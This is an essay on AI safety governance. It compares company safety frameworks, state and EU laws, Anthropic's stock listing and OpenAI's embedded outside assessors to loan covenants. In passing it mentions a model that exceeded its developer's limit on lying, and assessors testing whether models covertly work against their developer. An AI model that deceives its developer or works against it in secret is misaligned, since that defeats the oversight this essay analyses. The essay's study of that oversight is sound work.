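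The AI grades have no checkable probabilities attached. A C+ is better than a D+, but nobody knows whether it means half the chance of a catastrophe or almost the same chance. Good marks for a written policy also don't guarantee good conduct. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave xAI 57% for setting a risk tolerance, the highest of five companies. A month later, xAI reported that a model had far exceeded the company's new limit on lying.

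Raters could start by predicting smaller and more frequent events, such as security breaches or broken commitments. Even then, they would need patience. Suppose 10% of companies with good grades have a serious incident in the following six months, compared with 20% of those with poor grades. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 graded company-periods in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With nine companies graded twice a year and split evenly between the groups, that would take

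200 ÷ 9 ≈ 22 years.

Raters could shorten this by covering more companies or predicting more common events. They would also need companies to look for incidents equally hard and report them equally fully.

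## Disclosure and audit: what investors and regulators can see

A lender with a covenant-lite loan still learns a lot about the borrower. The contract normally requires the company to send its lenders accounts every quarter and audited accounts once a year. If the loan trades, its price also reflects what other investors think of the company's prospects.

Suppose earnings at the company that owes $500 million fall to $75 million. All its lenders can see this in the accounts, whether or not the loan has a maintenance covenant. With the covenant, they can threaten to demand repayment and bargain for better terms. Without it, a fund that holds $5 million of the loan can only keep or sell its share. At a price of 85 cents on the dollar, the fund loses $750,000 by selling, and the buyer has no more power over the company than the fund had.

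Information alone puts some pressure on a borrower. Other lenders treat a low loan price as a warning, so the company will probably pay more the next time it borrows. But its next loan may be years away, while the next covenant test is at most three months away. Lenders who can't act on what they learn also have less reason to study the accounts closely.

### California's Senate Bill 53

The first American laws on safety frameworks also rely mainly on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

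Each of these developers must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects its models' weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't specify any threshold, and it doesn't require a pause or the use of outside assessors.

The developer must then follow its framework, but it may also weaken it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about it, so a developer could in principle weaken a rule, release a model and then explain the change, all within the 30 days. A borrower needs its lenders' consent before it can loosen a covenant.

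With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't see the summaries sent to the office. In published documents, the developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

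The state can also learn of problems from employees and incident reports. Employees who manage the most serious risks can report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. But the definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt, and a loss of control counts only if it hurts someone or leads to a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Under this definition, the break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified.

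Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as "trust but verify" in a Carnegie Endowment report of that name. Companies design their own protections and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for assessing models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. So far the law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose. An earlier draft required annual independent audits, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, but the enacted text does not.

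Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. When Gallagher criticised this limit, Anthropic was reportedly approaching revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A fine of this size would cost less than almost any delay to a major model, though the bad publicity could matter.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Gallagher notes that developers must follow what they publish, but that New York, like California, largely leaves them to decide what a framework contains and to check it themselves.

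Illinois's SB 315 restores the audit requirement that California's legislators removed. It resembles the other two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but from 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require them. If the auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, a vague framework will make the audit easy to pass.

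The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it explains how to meet duties that the EU's AI Act makes compulsory. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. They send the framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries when they would help assess or reduce the risk. A developer can still amend its framework, but the regulator sees the new version and can question it.

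The European penalties are also much larger. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

The American laws may not last. SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher points out that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace the state laws.

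### Anthropic's two frameworks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which then still contained the pause commitment, remained separate and voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, because it sorts risks into tiers but does not bind Anthropic to particular safeguards at each tier. On this account, only the less detailed of the two documents has legal force.

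Anthropic says that its voluntary policy describes what it considers good practice, while separate documents cover legal requirements that go beyond it. The law does go further in some areas. SB 53 covers radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The voluntary policy has not listed any of these since February 2026, so it could not satisfy the law alone.

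That explains why Anthropic needs a second document but not why it should be vague. A likelier reason is that a company that can be fined for every broken promise will be careful about what it promises, and may be more ambitious in a policy that nobody can enforce. xAI used a single document for both purposes. Its limit on lying became legally binding in California, and six months later xAI replaced the limit with an overall judgement.

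Anthropic's pause commitment was in its voluntary policy, not its compliance framework, so California's rule about justifying changes presumably did not apply when Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic published its reasons anyway. If the commitment had been in the compliance framework, the attorney general could have sued Anthropic for ignoring it while it was in force.

Gallagher's criticism goes slightly too far in one respect. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic claimed to be following its voluntary policy and was not, the claim could violate the law even though the policy isn't binding.

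The voluntary policy also lets the public see more. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much the same kind of information as the quarterly summaries that California keeps confidential. Anthropic also has an outside party check each year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Such a review can find a missed deadline, but it doesn't assess whether the models are safe.

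Like Anthropic, OpenAI has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, while its *Preparedness Framework* contains the duty to halt at the Critical level. Whether California could enforce that duty may depend on how closely the *Frontier Governance Framework* incorporates the *Preparedness Framework*.

### What the stock listing added

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the company sold about $81 billion worth, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus that describes its business and the main risks to investors. Anthropic announced earlier in the year that it had sent a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for review. The SEC reviews whether a company has told investors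 enough, but does not decide whether its products are safe.

Warnings in a prospectus carry more legal weight than those in a blog post. The State of AI, a news site, argues that for years Anthropic could discuss catastrophic risk with little consequence to itself, and even benefit from its reputation for candour, whereas a prospectus makes it liable to the people deciding whether to buy its shares.

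This liability seems to have had an effect. Anthropic disclosed in its listing papers, and apparently not on its website, that it had met its threshold for automated research. The public therefore learned an important fact about AI safety from a document written for investors.

Such warnings are hard to interpret, however. Investors can sue over a risk the company left out but not over one it exaggerated, so companies tend to list every danger they can think of. A warning also doesn't oblige a company to do anything about the risk. Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model, which its listing papers neither required nor prevented.

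Securities law can make caution look like a risk, because a long pause would cost Anthropic revenue and investors would want to know how likely one was. They would be less interested in a danger that fell entirely on other people, unless it could lead to lawsuits, new laws or lost customers.

Anthropic's legal form partly offsets this. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' interests against its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for the lasting good of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said this might lead some investors to value the shares less. The legal form gives directors a defence if they choose a costly pause, but it doesn't require them to pause. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue a company for failing to balance these interests.

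Investors can also claim only for their own losses. Suppose someone bought 100 shares at the offer price of $83, and the price fell to $60 because of a serious security problem that the company had hidden in its prospectus. The investor could sue for up to $2,300. Someone who owned no shares but lost a business to a cyberattack made possible by the same problem would have no claim under securities law.

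The difference affects which risks are worth taking. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Suppose that releasing a model would add $50 billion to this value but carried a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroyed the company and did $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected losses are

shareholders: 1% × $1.75 trillion = $17.5 billion

everyone else: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion.

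Better disclosure would not stop shareholders from approving the release. Even fully informed, they would expect to gain $50 billion and lose $17.5 billion. They can't lose more than their shares are worth, however great the damage. SB 53 also treats shareholders' losses separately from other damage. It counts $1 billion of property damage from a single incident as catastrophic, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards that amount.

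### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Assessors who work inside a developer can see things it would never publish. In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face break-in emerged, Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI as well. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their tasks, which differ a good deal.

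| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
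| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some made public |

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

OpenAI's new agreement with Apollo has better publication terms than some earlier evaluations had. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its public account of testing GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account. Under the Apollo agreement, OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo could explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

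The access is still much narrower than an employee's. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

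Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of one assessor's terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because outsiders have no other way to study those models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

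The terms that Apollo and Transluce describe don't let them stop a training run or a release. Transluce can appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. It could also tell the committee if it found something alarming, but the committee would have to decide what to do. The assessors are therefore more like holders of a covenant-lite loan than lenders with a maintenance covenant, since they may learn of a problem early but can't demand anything in response. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions.

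*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for evidence that a model deceives its developer, because the public might want to know before the next release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns. That schedule would be close to a maintenance covenant's, whereas a six-week visit is more like the inspection a lender makes before granting a loan.

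A dispute about access began within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Talks were continuing in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

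Outsiders can't tell whose account of the agreement is right, but OpenAI has the stronger position because it controls the access Apollo needs, while Apollo's main means of pressure is to complain publicly. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to complain less, even if it takes no money. Apollo was evidently willing to risk losing access in this case.

The dispute also bears on regulation. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, and has offered outside assessors as an alternative. That alternative works only if the assessors can see enough to reach a conclusion.

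### Who would write the standards

Better access would not fix weak frameworks. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to follow. Audits therefore need a standard that the audited company didn't write.

American accounting offers a model. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the rules for companies' accounts, and the SEC oversees it. The AI equivalents are at an early stage. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute is starting to build ways to check developers' claims. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which covers how assessors work rather than how safe a model must be. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says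 the company wants to turn its experience into practices that governments and independent assessors can use. Its knowledge would be valuable, but it would also be helping to write the rules for its own audit.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments decide what results they want and license competing private regulators to work out how to achieve them. This could bring in expertise that governments lack. But if developers could choose their regulator, the regulators might compete by asking less of them, as lenders did with borrowers. The government would have to be willing to withdraw a lenient regulator's licence, and it would still need enough expertise to recognise that the regulator was lenient.

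The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards and that SB 53 is better for not trying. Anthropic's thresholds give this some support, since the company had to redefine automated research several times in a few months. But his argument is about who should write technical standards and how often they should change, and it doesn't follow that each developer should write its own.

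Loan contracts also suggest that a shared standard will not help much if the parties can choose a different measure. Auditors check a borrower's accounts, but American accounting rules don't define EBITDA, so borrowers negotiate their own definitions, including which expenses to add back. A standard for AI evaluations would have the same weakness if a developer could pass the standard tests and then base its release decisions on its own threshold.

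An audit requirement also needs a consequence for missing it. Even under a covenant-lite loan, a borrower that fails to deliver its audited accounts on time breaks its contract, usually after a short grace period, and lenders don't have to prove that the company is in trouble. Legislators could copy this term by barring developers from releasing their most capable models until an independent auditor has reported on them. The rule would sometimes delay a safe model and would give a few qualified auditors great influence. But a developer could no longer gain time by withholding access, because that would delay its own release.
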